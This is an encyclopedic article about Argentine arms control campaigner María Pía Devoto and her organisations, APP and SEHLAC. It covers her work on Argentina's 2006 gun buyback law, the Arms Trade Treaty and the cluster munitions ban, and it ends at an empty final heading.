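# María Pía Devoto: Argentine Arms Control Campaigner

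## Her career and the organisations she works through

María Pía Devoto, an Argentine arms control campaigner, directs the Asociación para Políticas Públicas (APP, the Association for Public Policies), a non-governmental organisation in Buenos Aires. She has also coordinated SEHLAC, a network of disarmament campaigners and groups in Latin America and the Caribbean. She first worked on small arms, which one person can carry and use, such as pistols and rifles. She has also campaigned against cluster munitions, which scatter many small explosives over an area, and against autonomous weapons, which use sensor data to select and attack targets without a person choosing each one.

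Very little about Devoto herself is in print. The two fullest accounts are a one-paragraph profile in *Forces of Change II* (2014), from UNLIREC, the United Nations' regional disarmament centre in Lima, and a short interview in *Strength in Diversity* (2022), from the International Action Network on Small Arms (IANSA), a worldwide coalition to which APP belongs. Jenny Morgan conducted the interview over Zoom in 2021. The rest is mostly UN speaker lists and campaigns' reports of their own events. Nearly all of this material comes from organisations that work with her or set out to honour her, so it is decent evidence for her titles and opinions but rather poor evidence for how much she contributed to any result.

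UNLIREC's profile starts in 2002, when she began working on disarmament. Neither the profile nor the IANSA interview mentions a degree, other training or an earlier job. Her public roles since 2002 are listed below.

| Year | Role |
|---|---|
| 2002 | Begins work on disarmament; APP forms in the same year |
| 2006 | Speaks for APP at the United Nations |
| 2009 | Has the title of director of APP by this year |
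| 2013 | Represents civil society when Argentina's government receives a disarmament award |
| 2014 | Appears in UNLIREC's volume as director of "APP-SEHLAC" |
| 2020 | Has the title of coordinator of SEHLAC |
| 2021–22 | Sits on the board of the Parliamentary Forum on Small Arms and Light Weapons for civil society |
| 2023 | Again has the title of coordinator of SEHLAC |

These are the years when someone recorded each title, and she may have held some posts for much longer. In 2014 UNLIREC also credited her with a leading part in three other coalitions: CLAVE, a Latin American coalition against armed violence; the Control Arms campaign for an arms trade treaty; and the Cluster Munition Coalition. At the time she was helping UNLIREC bring gender into its work on the Arms Trade Treaty, the 2013 agreement that sets rules for international transfers of conventional arms. UNLIREC had asked governments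 to propose women for the book and thanked Argentina for nominating so many. Her inclusion may therefore reflect some standing with Argentine officials.

### APP and the Argentine disarmament network

APP began in the aftermath of Argentina's economic and political collapse of 2001–02. IANSA's *Our members* lists APP's fields as international security, humanitarian disarmament, arms control and gender. Humanitarian disarmament starts from the harm weapons do to people rather than from the military balance between states. Devoto told IANSA that she is a feminist and agrees with the campaigns on abortion and the environment, "but my cause is guns".

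In 2004 APP and other Argentine groups formed the Red Argentina para el Desarme, or Argentine Network for Disarmament. Argentina then had 1.2 million legally owned guns and roughly as many illegal ones, and gunshot wounds killed ten people a day in 2003. The network drafted proposals for gun laws and took them to parliament and ministers. Devoto said this achieved very little for the first few years: "They received us, they were polite, blah blah blah".

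In July 2006, a gunman fired at random on a busy street, killed a university student, Alfredo Marcenac, injured six other people, and walked away. Shootings happened daily in Argentina and seldom got much press, but Marcenac came from a middle-class family, his parents campaigned, and the killer owned his gun legally. In August, a bill for a national buyback of firearms and ammunition reached Congress. The network worked with the government on the text, including the provisions for payment.

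Two years of lobbying had persuaded almost nobody, but the government acted within weeks of a single shooting. By then the network had a set of proposals and people who knew the subject, which is probably why officials turned to it. Marcenac's mother, Mónica Bouyssede, similarly says in UNLIREC's *Forces of Change IV* (2020) that the network took an active part in designing and running the programme, above all by giving talks in cities around the country.

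In her account of the buyback, Devoto emphasises the network's appeal to women, especially mothers, to persuade their sons and partners to hand in their guns. She told IANSA that even a criminal does what his mother tells him. She based her claim that the appeal worked on a survey by the network, in which people said they had come because their mothers asked. But the programme also paid cash with no questions asked, and Devoto herself called the anonymity and the publicity key, especially in small towns. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of the mothers' requests separately from that of the cash.

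Sources differ on how many guns the programme collected. In 2014 UNLIREC put the number at more than 100,000. In 2020 Lucía Gómez Consoli, a former official of the national firearms agency who describes herself as the programme's designer, put it at more than 200,000. IANSA, citing the government agency, gives over 300,000 for the years 2007 to 2015. The figures may differ because they cover different periods. Even the highest is only about an eighth of the legal and illegal guns that Argentina had in 2004, though that is a large number for a voluntary scheme.

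In 2013 the World Future Council (a foundation that promotes model laws), the UN's disarmament office and the Inter-Parliamentary Union gave Argentina's government an international prize for the programme. According to *Fuerza en la diversidad* (Masters, 2022), the Spanish edition of the IANSA interviews, the justice minister, Julio Alak, collected the prize and Devoto attended for the non-governmental side. By 2021 her stated aim had shifted to the link between guns and the killing of women. Masters cites Supreme Court figures that 24% of femicides in Argentina between 2017 and 2020 involved firearms. Devoto was meeting the women's ministry about this link and planning an online seminar against the idea that a gun protects its owner.

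She also told IANSA that she had generally not met hostility when raising these issues, which she put down to living in a big, progressive city with a sympathetic press. But Alejandra Otamendi, who promoted the buyback on behalf of the same network, told UNLIREC that opponents tried to delegitimise the network's position and attacked its members for being women, young and activists. Devoto's remark is best read as describing her own experience.

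APP has also been a training ground for at least one person, Carina Solmirano, who worked there as an arms control researcher, probably before she moved to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute in 2009. The Global Initiative's *Carina Solmirano* lists her later work at the Inter-American Development Bank, Argentina's security ministry and the ATT Monitor, a project that tracks how states apply the Arms Trade Treaty. She now heads the treaty's secretariat.

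The national network is still active, but in a much less friendly climate. In a July letter, the Red Argentina para el Desarme (2025) asked Congress to reject a government decree that loosened the rules on guns. The network saw the decree as part of a wider deregulation of the arms market that would bring more armed violence. The letter defended existing controls, whereas the network's founders had been asking for new ones twenty years earlier.

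### SEHLAC and the question of its coordinator

APP and similar groups campaign regionally through SEHLAC (Red de Seguridad Humana en Latinoamérica y el Caribe, the Human Security Network in Latin America and the Caribbean). UIA's *Seguridad Humana en América Latina y el Caribe (SEHLAC)*, an entry in the main directory of international organisations, dates the network to 2008 and describes its aim as reducing armed violence in the region through awareness-raising, lobbying and work on public policy.

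There seems to be no published list of SEHLAC's founders, but the Monitor's *Camilo Serna* describes one of them. Serna, an electronic engineer with a master's degree in human rights, is deputy director of the Colombian Campaign to Ban Landmines. He was in the civil society team at the talks that produced the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans those weapons, in 2008. SEHLAC was founded the same year and probably grew out of the campaign for the treaty, though nobody involved has published an account of how it began.

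SEHLAC's known members include both organisations, such as APP, and individuals. Wanda Muñoz of Mexico, who specialises in helping people injured by mines and other explosives, told the Nobel Women's Initiative that she joined after working on the landmine and cluster munition treaties, and began working on autonomous weapons through the network. Cristian Wittmann, a legal scholar, is also a member. The Toda Peace Institute's *Cesar Jaramillo* links the network to Jaramillo and his organisation, Project Ploughshares in Canada, so membership extends beyond the region. SEHLAC also belongs to larger coalitions. It has sat on the steering committee of Stop Killer Robots, the international campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, and on the steering group of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN).

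The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Global meeting in Buenos Aires* introduced Devoto as SEHLAC's coordinator in February 2020, when she spoke at the campaign's press conference and led the team that organised its meeting. Her UNLIREC profile describes her speciality as creating and managing civil society networks and building up the organisations in them. The coordinator's job appears to combine the roles of spokesperson and organiser. Nothing suggests that a coordinator can commit the member groups to a position they do not share.

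Devoto was still SEHLAC's coordinator in 2023. The most recent evidence is an undated online list of women in disarmament from UNLIREC, which names Maria Eugenia Villarreal as SEHLAC's regional coordinator and a member of ICAN's steering committee. The list mentions a book from 2025 and was online by March 2026. Villarreal is therefore best described as the current coordinator and Devoto as a former one. The handover took place between 2023 and early 2026, but no announcement of it has turned up. "Coordinator" and "regional coordinator" could be separate posts held by two people at once, but that would be surprising in a network this size.

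### How such groups take part in arms treaties

Only states can adopt or join a treaty. Non-governmental organisations usually attend UN arms talks as observers. They register, sit at the back, speak when the chair gives them a slot, and leave when delegations decide to meet in private. Much of their work happens before and between sessions, with diplomats who may be covering several subjects at once from a small mission and often welcome a short, well-argued paper.

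An undated briefing on autonomous weapons that circulates under SEHLAC's name advises governments in the region to focus their comments on which factors determine how much human control over a weapon is necessary, and on whether they want a binding ban or some other form of regulation. A foreign ministry with no specialist on the subject could build a statement from that. Campaigners sometimes contribute to the text of a treaty as well. Muñoz drew on years of work with survivors to contribute to the provisions on victim assistance in the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

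Legislators matter because a signed treaty usually needs parliamentary approval and then a national law to give it effect. Daisy Tourné, the Uruguayan politician who wrote her country's firearms law, told UNLIREC that the first bill dated from 2004 and that Congress passed the law only in 2014. She recalled that she was very much alone at the start and that her first supporters were civil society groups, which in time won over other members. At the time of the interview, Tourné was president of the Parliamentary Forum on Small Arms and Light Weapons, which brings together more than 230 members of parliament from over 80 countries. Devoto sat on the forum's board, and a seat there gives a campaigner regular access to the people who vote on gun laws.

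Small groups can offer research too, since governments seldom volunteer evidence against themselves. Serna, for instance, is also the Colombia researcher for the Monitor, which tracks what states do about landmines and cluster munitions.

Almost all of this work goes through coalitions. APP is too small to follow every meeting in Geneva and New York, and a delegate from another continent would have little reason to listen to it. As part of SEHLAC, it speaks for a region and has a say in what a worldwide campaign asks for. But working this way makes credit hard to assign. Around 15 groups from Latin America and the Caribbean, most of them led by women, belong to IANSA alone, and the same few dozen people appear in coalition after coalition under different titles.

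### The consensus rule

How far this lobbying can get depends heavily on how a forum makes decisions. Many UN disarmament bodies work by consensus, including the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the framework treaty under which states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. The chair presents a text, asks whether any state objects, and adopts it if none does, so a single objection can block it.

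Under a consensus rule, one state can block negotiations on a ban that a hundred others want, without persuading anybody or offering anything in return. In a majority vote it would lose. The rule also affects the text long before the final session. A chair who knows that a phrase will draw an objection tends to remove it early, so the draft drifts towards whatever the most reluctant government will accept. The rule often covers procedure as well, including the agenda and the mandate for the next round of talks, so a determined state can slow a process down without arguing about its substance.

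Wittmann, the SEHLAC member, has written of a "tyranny of consensus" in diplomacy, often driven by a vocal minority. Campaigners mostly share that view, but there is a serious argument for the consensus rule. States with large arsenals take part in bodies like the CCW partly because nobody there can outvote them. If they left, the remaining governments could agree on a stronger treaty, but it would not cover most of the weapons in question.

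When a veto blocks a ban, its supporters can keep negotiating and accept a weaker text. They can also take the matter to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote, or to a separate conference of willing states with its own rules, as supporters of the cluster munitions ban did. Both of these routes allow them to finish a treaty over the objections of a few states, but it binds only the states that join.

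## Small arms and the Arms Trade Treaty

In January 2006 Devoto spoke for IANSA at a United Nations meeting in New York, where governments were preparing the first review of the UN Programme of Action on small arms. The programme is a set of voluntary measures against illegal trafficking that all of them had accepted in 2001. PRIO's *Overview of governmental statements made at the small arms PrepCom* (2006) dates the meeting to 9–20 January. IANSA split its speaking time among member groups from several continents, and the United Nations speakers' list has APP under "national regulation", which includes the laws on who may own a gun.

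In 2001 the United States refused to accept any restriction on civilian gun ownership in the UN Programme of Action on small arms, and the final text contains none. Devoto argued for putting the issue back in, saying that civilians hold 60% of the world's small arms. Nearly all illegal guns, she argued, were made legally and later diverted to the illegal market, so a state that strictly controls legal guns will cut off the illegal market's supply.

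Her 60% now looks low. The Small Arms Survey, a research centre in Geneva, put the civilian share at about three quarters in 2007 and at 85% in 2018, or 857 million of roughly a billion firearms. Some of that rise comes from better counting. Nearly half of the civilian guns in the 2018 estimate were in the United States, so the world figure is a poor guide to Argentina, but it does support her view that a programme which omits civilian guns leaves out most of the world's guns.

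She offered two Argentine cases. In September 2004 a 15-year-old in Carmen de Patagones took his father's service pistol to school and killed three classmates. Devoto counted four wounded, but the history of the disarmament network by Red Argentina para el Desarme (2023) gives five. The other case was a road-rage killing by a licensed gun owner, almost certainly that of Pablo Piccioli, an 18-year-old student. An adviser to a private security firm shot Piccioli during a traffic argument in October 2005. The national firearms registry had authorised the adviser to own the gun.

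Both cases show that legal guns kill people, but they are weaker evidence for her argument about diversion because neither gun had entered the illegal market. The gun used at Patagones belonged to a coast guard officer who carried it for work. Her foreign example, Brazil, fits her argument better. It had passed a disarmament statute in 2003 and had since collected more than 450,000 guns.

Her recommendations included background checks on buyers, safe storage and limits on ammunition. Safe storage might have kept the pistol from the boy in Patagones. Background checks depend on the competence of the person who carries them out. The man who killed Alfredo Marcenac that July had a licence based on an examination by an orthopaedic doctor with no psychiatric training, and he had already opened fire on a bus, a café and a train. Limits on ammunition also affect people who already own a gun.

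### The gun owners' case

Speakers for hunters, sport shooters and manufacturers addressed the same meeting. According to the United Nations press summary, one of them said that most of the international trade in firearms supplies civilian hunting and sport shooting. He argued that simply extending the rules would do little against illegal traffic, and he wanted governments to enforce their existing export controls and narrow their definitions of brokering (arranging arms deals between other parties).

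Gun owners usually add that criminals do not apply for licences, so stricter licensing burdens law-abiding people and may leave them defenceless at home. This argument wins votes, as it did in October 2005, when almost two thirds of Brazilian voters rejected a ban on gun sales, three months before Devoto held up Brazil as a model.

The Argentine network replies that most gun deaths start with quarrels. It cites a 2015 study of homicides in the city of Buenos Aires, in which 52% arose from arguments, fights or family conflicts, 10% from robbery and 8% from self-defence. The data are old, as the network itself complains, and cover one city. They also do not show how many of the killers held their guns legally, which is the point in dispute.

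The gun owners have a better argument about supply than campaigners tend to admit. *Seminario Managua 31 de Enero 2008* (2008), a talk on APP's research, lists the sources of illegal guns as dealers, thefts from homes, smuggling, military and police arsenals, and stores of confiscated weapons. Licensing private owners does nothing about the last two, so a government that wants to cut off the illegal market's supply also has to secure its own weapons.

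The two-week New York meeting ended without a draft text, according to Rebecca Peters, then IANSA's director, who wrote for the Acronym Institute that a handful of governments had blocked even the mildest proposals. At the review conference in June, Devoto's own government took the same position as she had. Speaking for the South American trade bloc MERCOSUR and its associated states, Argentina (2006) urged states to tighten their rules on acquiring and possessing guns so that legal weapons would not reach the illegal market. It is unknown whether Devoto had persuaded anyone in the delegation. The conference closed without an agreed document.

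### The network and the 2006 gun law

Peters attended the launch of the Argentine Disarmament Network in November 2004. A month later the interior minister, Aníbal Fernández, told the network that a national gun exchange would start before the end of the year. It did not, and in December 2005 he promised it again without giving a date. President Néstor Kirchner met the network three weeks after Marcenac's death, and in August he moved the firearms registry from the defence ministry to the interior ministry.

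The bill that followed had technical faults, and many legislators preferred their own. According to the Managua talk, APP in particular followed the bill through Congress and proposed a new text. On 5 December 2006, APP held a conference on foreign gun collections, and the next day it held a workshop at the foreign ministry to settle the details of the Argentine scheme. Congress passed the law on 20 December.

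Several provisions show the hand of people who had studied other countries' schemes:

- Staff disabled each gun on the spot, so that nobody could resell it. The pro-gun lobby attacked this rule, but by then it was in the statute.
- Owners received an amnesty for illegal possession and gave no name.
- Payment came as a cheque that anyone could cash without identification. Brazil had paid into bank accounts, which ended anonymity and probably kept poorer people away.
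- The price, from 100 to 450 pesos, did not depend on the gun's condition, which spared staff from haggling with armed people.

The law also required the police and armed forces to take a new inventory of their weapons and report losses to Congress every three months, so it dealt with weapons lost from state arsenals as well as with private owners.

Collection began in July 2007. APP surveyed participants in Morón, a municipality near the capital, and half of them said they would not have handed in their gun without the money. Mothers, whom Devoto emphasises, may still have raised the subject at home, but the survey suggests that the appeal to families would have collected far fewer guns without the payment.

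The network's history puts the total at 208,483 guns and about 2.1 million rounds of ammunition over 15 years. It also records that the state destroyed 381,650 guns in that time. This probably explains IANSA's much higher figure of over 300,000 "collected and destroyed", which seems to include guns that police or courts had seized.

Collections fell from about 120 guns a day in the first phase to about 60. The network blames the registry's new management, which in 2009 stopped planning the programme with civil society. Results in Necochea, the Marcenacs' home town, lend this some support, since local campaigning there brought in 899 guns from 90,000 inhabitants. But the owners keenest to get rid of their guns presumably came first, and the network concedes that novelty helped at the start. The share of Argentines with a gun in their surroundings fell from 9.8% in 2005 to 7.1% in 2009, and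 the health ministry credited the programme. It is much less certain that fewer people died, because someone planning a robbery or a suicide is unlikely to hand in the weapon.

APP's part in the law is well documented, but neither the network's history nor the Managua talk credits Devoto by name. The evidence for her own part is her interview and the fact that she was already speaking for APP in 2006. She very likely contributed, but nobody has recorded which parts of the work she did.

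In 2015 Congress unanimously created a stronger control agency, another of the network's founding demands. Since then the network has mostly been on the defensive. In 2024 the government proposed letting owners regularise undeclared guns. El Marplatense's *El Gobierno presentará un proyecto de ley para regularizar la tenencia* reports the government's argument that more than 800,000 firearms were held irregularly and that the country needed a complete, modern register. Red Argentina para el Desarme (2024) objected that existing controls could not even keep guns from people suspected of gender-based violence. It asked deputies to vote separately on renewing the surrender programme and to hear specialists first.

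The government's bill became law. Owners have 360 days to register undeclared guns without penalty, according to La Voz de San Justo's *Armas de fuego el gobierno otorga un año para declarar piezas*, and the surrender programme continues until the end of 2027. By the logic of Devoto's 2006 speech, this has some benefit, because a registered gun is easier to trace than a hidden one. But an amnesty also risks legalising guns in homes where a proper check would have refused them.

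### What the Arms Trade Treaty requires

National law can do little about a gun that another country sells to the wrong buyer. The Control Arms campaign, which IANSA, Amnesty International and Oxfam ran from 2003 to 2013, called for a treaty on such sales and had supporters in more than 150 countries.

The resulting Arms Trade Treaty covers conventional arms from battle tanks to pistols. It bans some exports regardless of any benefit to the exporter. A government must refuse a sale that would break a UN Security Council embargo or another of its treaty obligations. It must also refuse if it knows that the buyer would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes, including attacks on civilians.

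If no ban applies, the government must assess whether the arms would undermine peace and security, and whether anyone could use them for serious violations of human rights law or the laws of war, for terrorism or for organised crime. It must also consider the risk of serious gender-based violence. Masters stresses that the treaty names this risk explicitly, which no earlier arms treaty had done. The government then looks for ways to reduce the danger, such as guarantees from the buyer. If an "overriding" risk remains, it must refuse.

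The treaty does not define "overriding". Maritza Chan, who negotiated for Costa Rica, recalls in *Civil Society and Disarmament 2014* (Garcia, Chan and colleagues, 2015) that her country, Switzerland and others wanted states to refuse whenever there was a "substantial" risk of such violations. "Overriding" lets an exporter admit a substantial risk and still decide that other considerations outweigh it. The exporter also makes this judgment itself, since the treaty has no inspectors and no court.

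Small arms were a priority for most Latin American governments, and Chan calls their inclusion in the treaty a triumph. But the preamble acknowledges lawful ownership for sport and recreation, and the treaty leaves national gun laws alone. The treaty therefore addresses diversion, as Devoto had argued for in 2006, but omits background checks, storage and the other measures she had asked for on private owners.

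### The Buenos Aires workshop and the vote

Argentina was one of the seven governments that drafted the 2006 General Assembly resolution beginning the Arms Trade Treaty process. An Argentine ambassador, Roberto García Moritán, chaired the preparatory talks and the first negotiating conference in July 2012.

That March, APP, Parliamentarians for Global Action and Project Ploughshares organised two days of workshops in Buenos Aires for legislators, officials and specialists from the MERCOSUR countries. Control Arms gives the dates as 29 and 30 March but no year, though its reference to negotiations "this July" points to 2012. García Moritán, the chair of the talks, opened with the rules of procedure, the possible outcomes and the difficulties for Latin America.

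Margarita Stolbizer, a lawyer and the founder of a small centre-left party, GEN, also spoke. She sat in Argentina's Chamber of Deputies and on the executive committee of Parliamentarians for Global Action. She called for an international standard to stop the diversion of arms to criminal organisations, terrorists and drug traffickers. The account does not mention Devoto, although her organisation was a host.

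The July conference failed when the United States, followed by Russia and others, asked for more time. A second conference met in March 2013 under Peter Woolcott of Australia. It also required consensus, and Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the text on 28 March. Its supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The treaty came into force in December 2014.

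Two of the world's largest arms exporters, Russia and the United States, are not parties to the treaty. Russia abstained in the vote and has never signed. The United States voted in favour and signed, then announced in 2019 that it would not ratify.

### Ammunition, 2025–26

Argentina presided over the treaty's annual conference in August 2025, a month after the disarmament network had asked Congress to reject the loosening of domestic gun rules. Ambassador Carlos Foradori, who chaired the conference, made bringing in more states the priority. MAG, a British charity that works on landmines and arms control, reported pressure on the treaty's budget and a British proposal for a five-year strategy to keep priorities consistent from one presidency to the next.

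APP has recently focused on ammunition. The treaty's export tests apply to ammunition, but its article on diversion covers only the weapons themselves. In December 2023 the General Assembly adopted a voluntary Global Framework that covers ammunition from production to disposal. On 6 and 7 August 2026 APP held a workshop on the subject in Puerto Iguazú, where Argentina borders Brazil and Paraguay, with participants from MERCOSUR countries and Chile. The participants said that states need to exchange information faster, both internally and with each other, and to mark ammunition more uniformly so that investigators can trace a round to the point where it was diverted.

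In its statement to the treaty's 2026 conference, the Association for Public Policies proposed that states use the Global Framework's tools when they revise their national controls under the treaty. It also proposed that officials who work on the two agreements share information instead of building parallel systems, and that the treaty's working group on implementation study how the agreements fit together and collect good practices. The statement names no speaker. The Spanish version, from the Asociación para Políticas Públicas, identifies the group as a member of Control Arms.

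These requests are more modest than what Devoto asked for in 2006. None creates a new obligation or affects private owners, so a reluctant government can accept them more easily. Their success in practice depends on whether states pay for marking and record-keeping, because a customs officer at Puerto Iguazú cannot trace unmarked cartridges.

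## The campaign against cluster munitions

Devoto's second campaign, to outlaw cluster munitions, overlapped with her campaign for the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates the trade in weapons that remain legal. She spoke as director of APP, which belongs to the Cluster Munition Coalition, an alliance that non-governmental organisations launched in 2003.

A cluster munition scatters dozens or hundreds of small explosives, called submunitions, which can land across several football fields and hit both soldiers and civilians. Many submunitions fail to explode and lie on the ground until a farmer or a child disturbs them, sometimes decades later. *Cluster Bomb-Free Region?* (Páez, 2007) put the failure rate at 5 to 30%.

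### The Oslo Process

In November 2006 the members of the CCW, where a single state can block a decision, rejected a proposal to negotiate a ban. Norway then started separate talks. At the first meeting, in Oslo in February 2007, 46 governments agreed to finish a treaty by the end of 2008. The United States stayed away and had no veto, though Thomas Nash, the coalition's coordinator, told Páez that it influenced the talks through other countries. On 30 May 2008 negotiators in Dublin adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which took effect on 1 August 2010. Members may not use, make, stockpile or transfer the weapons. They must destroy their stocks within eight years, clear contaminated land within ten and help victims.

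Mexico and Peru belonged to the core group of seven countries that led the work. According to the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Latin American States Plot Path to Eradicate Cluster Bombs* (2009), Mexico, Peru, Costa Rica and Ecuador all hosted important meetings, and the region's diplomats championed the rules on helping victims. At the Lima meeting in May 2007, Peru proposed making Latin America the first region free of cluster munitions. Its officials did not mention that their own air force had Russian and Spanish cluster bombs for its fighter planes. Peru was the last member to finish destroying its stocks, in December 2023.

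### What Devoto said about Argentina

In Lima, Argentina backed an exception for munitions whose submunitions destroy themselves if they fail to explode on impact. The country had once developed such a weapon, an artillery shell with 63 submunitions. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Argentina Cluster Munition Ban Policy* cites military officials who said the shell never reached full production or entered service. Campaigners opposed the exception. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch said field studies had shown no reduction in the danger to civilians.

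During the talks, Argentina came to support a total ban. It had destroyed its French and American cluster bombs by 2005, and in Dublin it joined in adopting the treaty, but it stayed away from the signing ceremony in December 2008.

On 14 September 2009, as a regional conference on the treaty opened in Santiago, Devoto criticised Argentina and Brazil for not joining the treaty. By then, 15 of the 33 Latin American and Caribbean states had signed. She said that Argentina and Brazil "argue for these indiscriminate weapons" while Chile, Colombia and Peru were destroying theirs. She added that by staying out, the two countries were undermining "regional security and solidarity" and damaging Latin America's reputation as a leader on human rights.

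This was fair to Brazil, the region's last producer, which had promised to attend the Lima meeting and then pulled out. But it was rather unfair to Argentina, which had got rid of its weapons before any of the three countries she praised and was asking for a stricter ban than the one proposed.

Devoto's next statement was better aimed. Before the treaty took effect, the Cluster Munition Coalition published weekly appeals to individual countries, and on 31 May 2010 it appealed to Argentina. "Argentina can't have it both ways," Devoto said in the coalition's *Countdown to entry into force* (2010), arguing that it could not call for a ban and then refuse to join the treaty that contained one. Here she accepted that the government meant what it said and asked it to act accordingly. She also had a deadline, since countries could sign only until 1 August. After that they would have to accede, a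 single step that usually requires parliament's approval first.

The coalition also drew on Argentina's own history. In 1982, during the war over the Falklands/Malvinas, Britain dropped cluster bombs with more than 15,000 submunitions on Argentine positions. At the failure rates Páez gives, at least 750 submunitions, and perhaps several thousand, would have remained on the ground unexploded. The example was awkward for Argentina because Britain had joined the treaty and Argentina had not. It is not the best illustration of harm to civilians, since the targets were troops.

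### The dispute over the loopholes

Argentina's stated reasons have hardly changed in years. In 2018, its delegation told the treaty's members in a statement, *Intervención Delegación argentina*, that the text was not ambitious enough. It objected in particular to Articles 2 and 21, which it considered contrary to a total ban and to the principle of non-discrimination.

Article 2 defines a cluster munition and exempts certain advanced weapons. To be exempt, a munition must contain fewer than ten submunitions, each of which weighs more than four kilograms and can detect and attack a single target. Each submunition must also have an electronic self-destruct mechanism and a feature that deactivates it if that mechanism fails. Only a few arms industries make such weapons. Argentina's abandoned shell, with its 63 submunitions, would be illegal. When Argentine diplomats speak of discrimination,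 they presumably mean that countries with advanced industries can keep their weapons while others must give up simpler ones. They have a point about fairness, but the exemption is too narrow to cover the weapons that scatter hundreds of submunitions over fields and towns.

Article 21 is more serious because it allows members to take part in military operations with states outside the treaty, even if those states might use cluster munitions. A member may not use the weapons itself, or expressly ask an ally to use them when the member alone controls the choice of munition. It must also try to discourage their use. But its officers can plan and fight alongside an ally that uses them. Argentina objected strongly to this provision during the negotiations.

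Later events give Argentina's position some support. The treaty forbids members to assist anyone with banned activities, but the scope of that rule is disputed. Between July 2023 and October 2024 the United States announced at least seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine, and according to the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025*, some of the weapons crossed Germany, a member. In August 2026 the US State Department told Congress of a planned delivery of almost 50,000 more from Türkiye to Ukraine, involving companies from Bulgaria, another member. These cases concern transit and trade rather than joint operations, so Article 21 is only part of the problem, but they show that members can be involved in supplying the banned weapons without using them.

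The coalition answered in 2010 that governments could not have negotiated so strong a treaty anywhere else, and that Argentina could help ensure a strict interpretation only by joining. The first claim has held up well, since in 2011 CCW members failed to agree even on a weaker protocol, which campaigners opposed because it would have legitimised cluster munitions. Article 21 also made it easier for allies of the United States to join, and 23 of NATO's 32 members now belong to the treaty. Without Article 21, the treaty would probably have been stricter but bound far fewer European armies.

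The second claim is true but suggests more influence than members have had. Only members can vote on amendments, and they have the most say when the treaty's meetings discuss what it allows. For example, the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Summary of the Informal Regional Consultations with the Americas Group* (2026) records that in February Panama raised the interpretation of Articles 1 and 21 and called for stronger prohibitions. Members have been free to press for a strict reading since 2010, but the disagreement continues.

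Even so, the campaigners have the better argument. Argentina has not closed either loophole by staying out, and nothing in Article 21 would oblige it to join an operation with a state that uses cluster munitions. As a member, it could forbid its own forces to join such operations and ban the advanced weapons that Article 2 exempts, which would give it the total ban it wants, at least at home.

There are also reasons to doubt that Argentina's stated objections are its only ones. Its delegation said in 2018 that it wanted a total ban or, failing that, a significant reduction without discrimination. The treaty's members have destroyed 1.49 million cluster munitions, which is at least a significant reduction. A leaked American cable from May 2008 reported that Argentina's foreign ministry supported a total ban in theory but was "counting on a decision of partial prohibition". That was an American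 diplomat's impression and may have been wrong.

Officials may want to keep their options open. Argentina has said it does not intend to make cluster munitions, but outside the treaty it remains free to do so. A country can value that freedom even if it owns none of the weapons. Lithuania never had any, yet in March 2025 it became the first member to leave the treaty, saying it needed every means of defence against the threat from Russia.

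### A zone on the model of Tlatelolco

In its 2010 appeal the coalition also asked Argentina to help create a regional zone free of cluster munitions. It cited the Treaty of Tlatelolco, the 1967 agreement that made Latin America a zone free of nuclear weapons. That precedent gives some hope that holdouts will eventually join, since Argentina itself did not ratify the treaty until 1994. But no Latin American country had nuclear weapons to give up, while several had cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions in the Americas and Caribbean* (2008) listed Brazil, Chile, Cuba and Peru as holding stocks, and Brazil and Chile as past exporters.

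Chile's government tried to advance the idea on 12 and 13 December 2013, when representatives of 24 states met in Santiago. They adopted a declaration calling for joint action towards the "total eradication" of cluster munitions. They also drew up elements of a regional plan, which included networks of government experts, a commitment never to use the weapons and a call for every state to join the relevant treaties. They hoped to finish the plan before the convention's members met in Costa Rica the following September.

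Devoto praised the meeting in the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Santiago conference commits to a cluster munition-free zone in Latin America* (2013). She saw the agreement between members and non-members on further steps as evidence of the region's "permanent commitment" to disarmament. Her tone was much warmer than in her 2009 speech, probably out of tact, since Argentina had just adopted the declaration. Argentina's representative had also told the meeting that the government's position on joining the convention had not changed. Brazil was not among the 24 states.

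Four participating states had never signed the convention: Argentina, Belize, Cuba and Saint Lucia. All except Argentina have since joined. The meeting may have helped, though each government also had its own reasons. The plan relied on states joining the existing convention, so every state that stays out leaves a gap in the zone.

### Declarations in Congress and abstentions at the UN

On 2 June 2010, two days after Devoto's "both ways" statement, the foreign affairs committee of Argentina's Chamber of Deputies approved a draft declaration asking the government to consider signing the convention soon. The Cámara de Diputados de la Nación Argentina's *Orden del Día Nº 495* (2010) lists Natalia Gambaro as the declaration's author and does not mention Devoto or APP. The committee probably already had Gambaro's draft when Devoto spoke.

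The committee members who signed the report came from across the political spectrum and included the left-wing film director Fernando Solanas, the future security minister Patricia Bullrich and Margarita Stolbizer, who later spoke at APP's workshop on the arms trade. But such a declaration does not bind the president. It is unclear whether the full chamber ever voted on it, and the government let the August deadline for signing pass.

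Stolbizer took up the subject again after Russia invaded Ukraine. In May 2022 she and twelve other deputies condemned the use of cluster munitions there and proposed that Argentina join the convention. She resubmitted the proposal in 2023, 2024 and 2025, the last time without co-signatories. Stolbizer (2025) argued in *Proyecto de declaración* that joining would fit Argentina's commitment to human rights and the laws of war. Argentina had still not joined by September 2026, and the yearly resubmissions suggest that the chamber never adopted her text.

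APP has campaigned for Argentina to join the convention and may well have talked to Stolbizer about it. However, Stolbizer does not mention Devoto in the 2025 draft, and she supported Gambaro's proposal almost two years before the APP workshop. There is no good reason to credit Devoto with either woman's initiative.

The UN General Assembly has voted every year since 2015 on a resolution promoting the convention, and Argentina abstained each time through 2024. Argentina's Mission to the UN gave the familiar objections to Articles 2 and 21 in its *Explanation of vote on projects of resolution of the group "Conventional Arms"*. Brazil also abstained in November 2023, when the committee approved the resolution by 139 votes to 1. In December 2025 the Assembly adopted the resolution by 138 votes to 2, with 35 abstentions. The votes against came from Russia and, for the first time, the United States.

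Argentina long cited its presence at the convention's meetings as proof that it still supported a total ban. It attended every meeting as an observer until at least 2021, but it was not among the 13 non-members at the September 2024 meeting.

### The region in 2026

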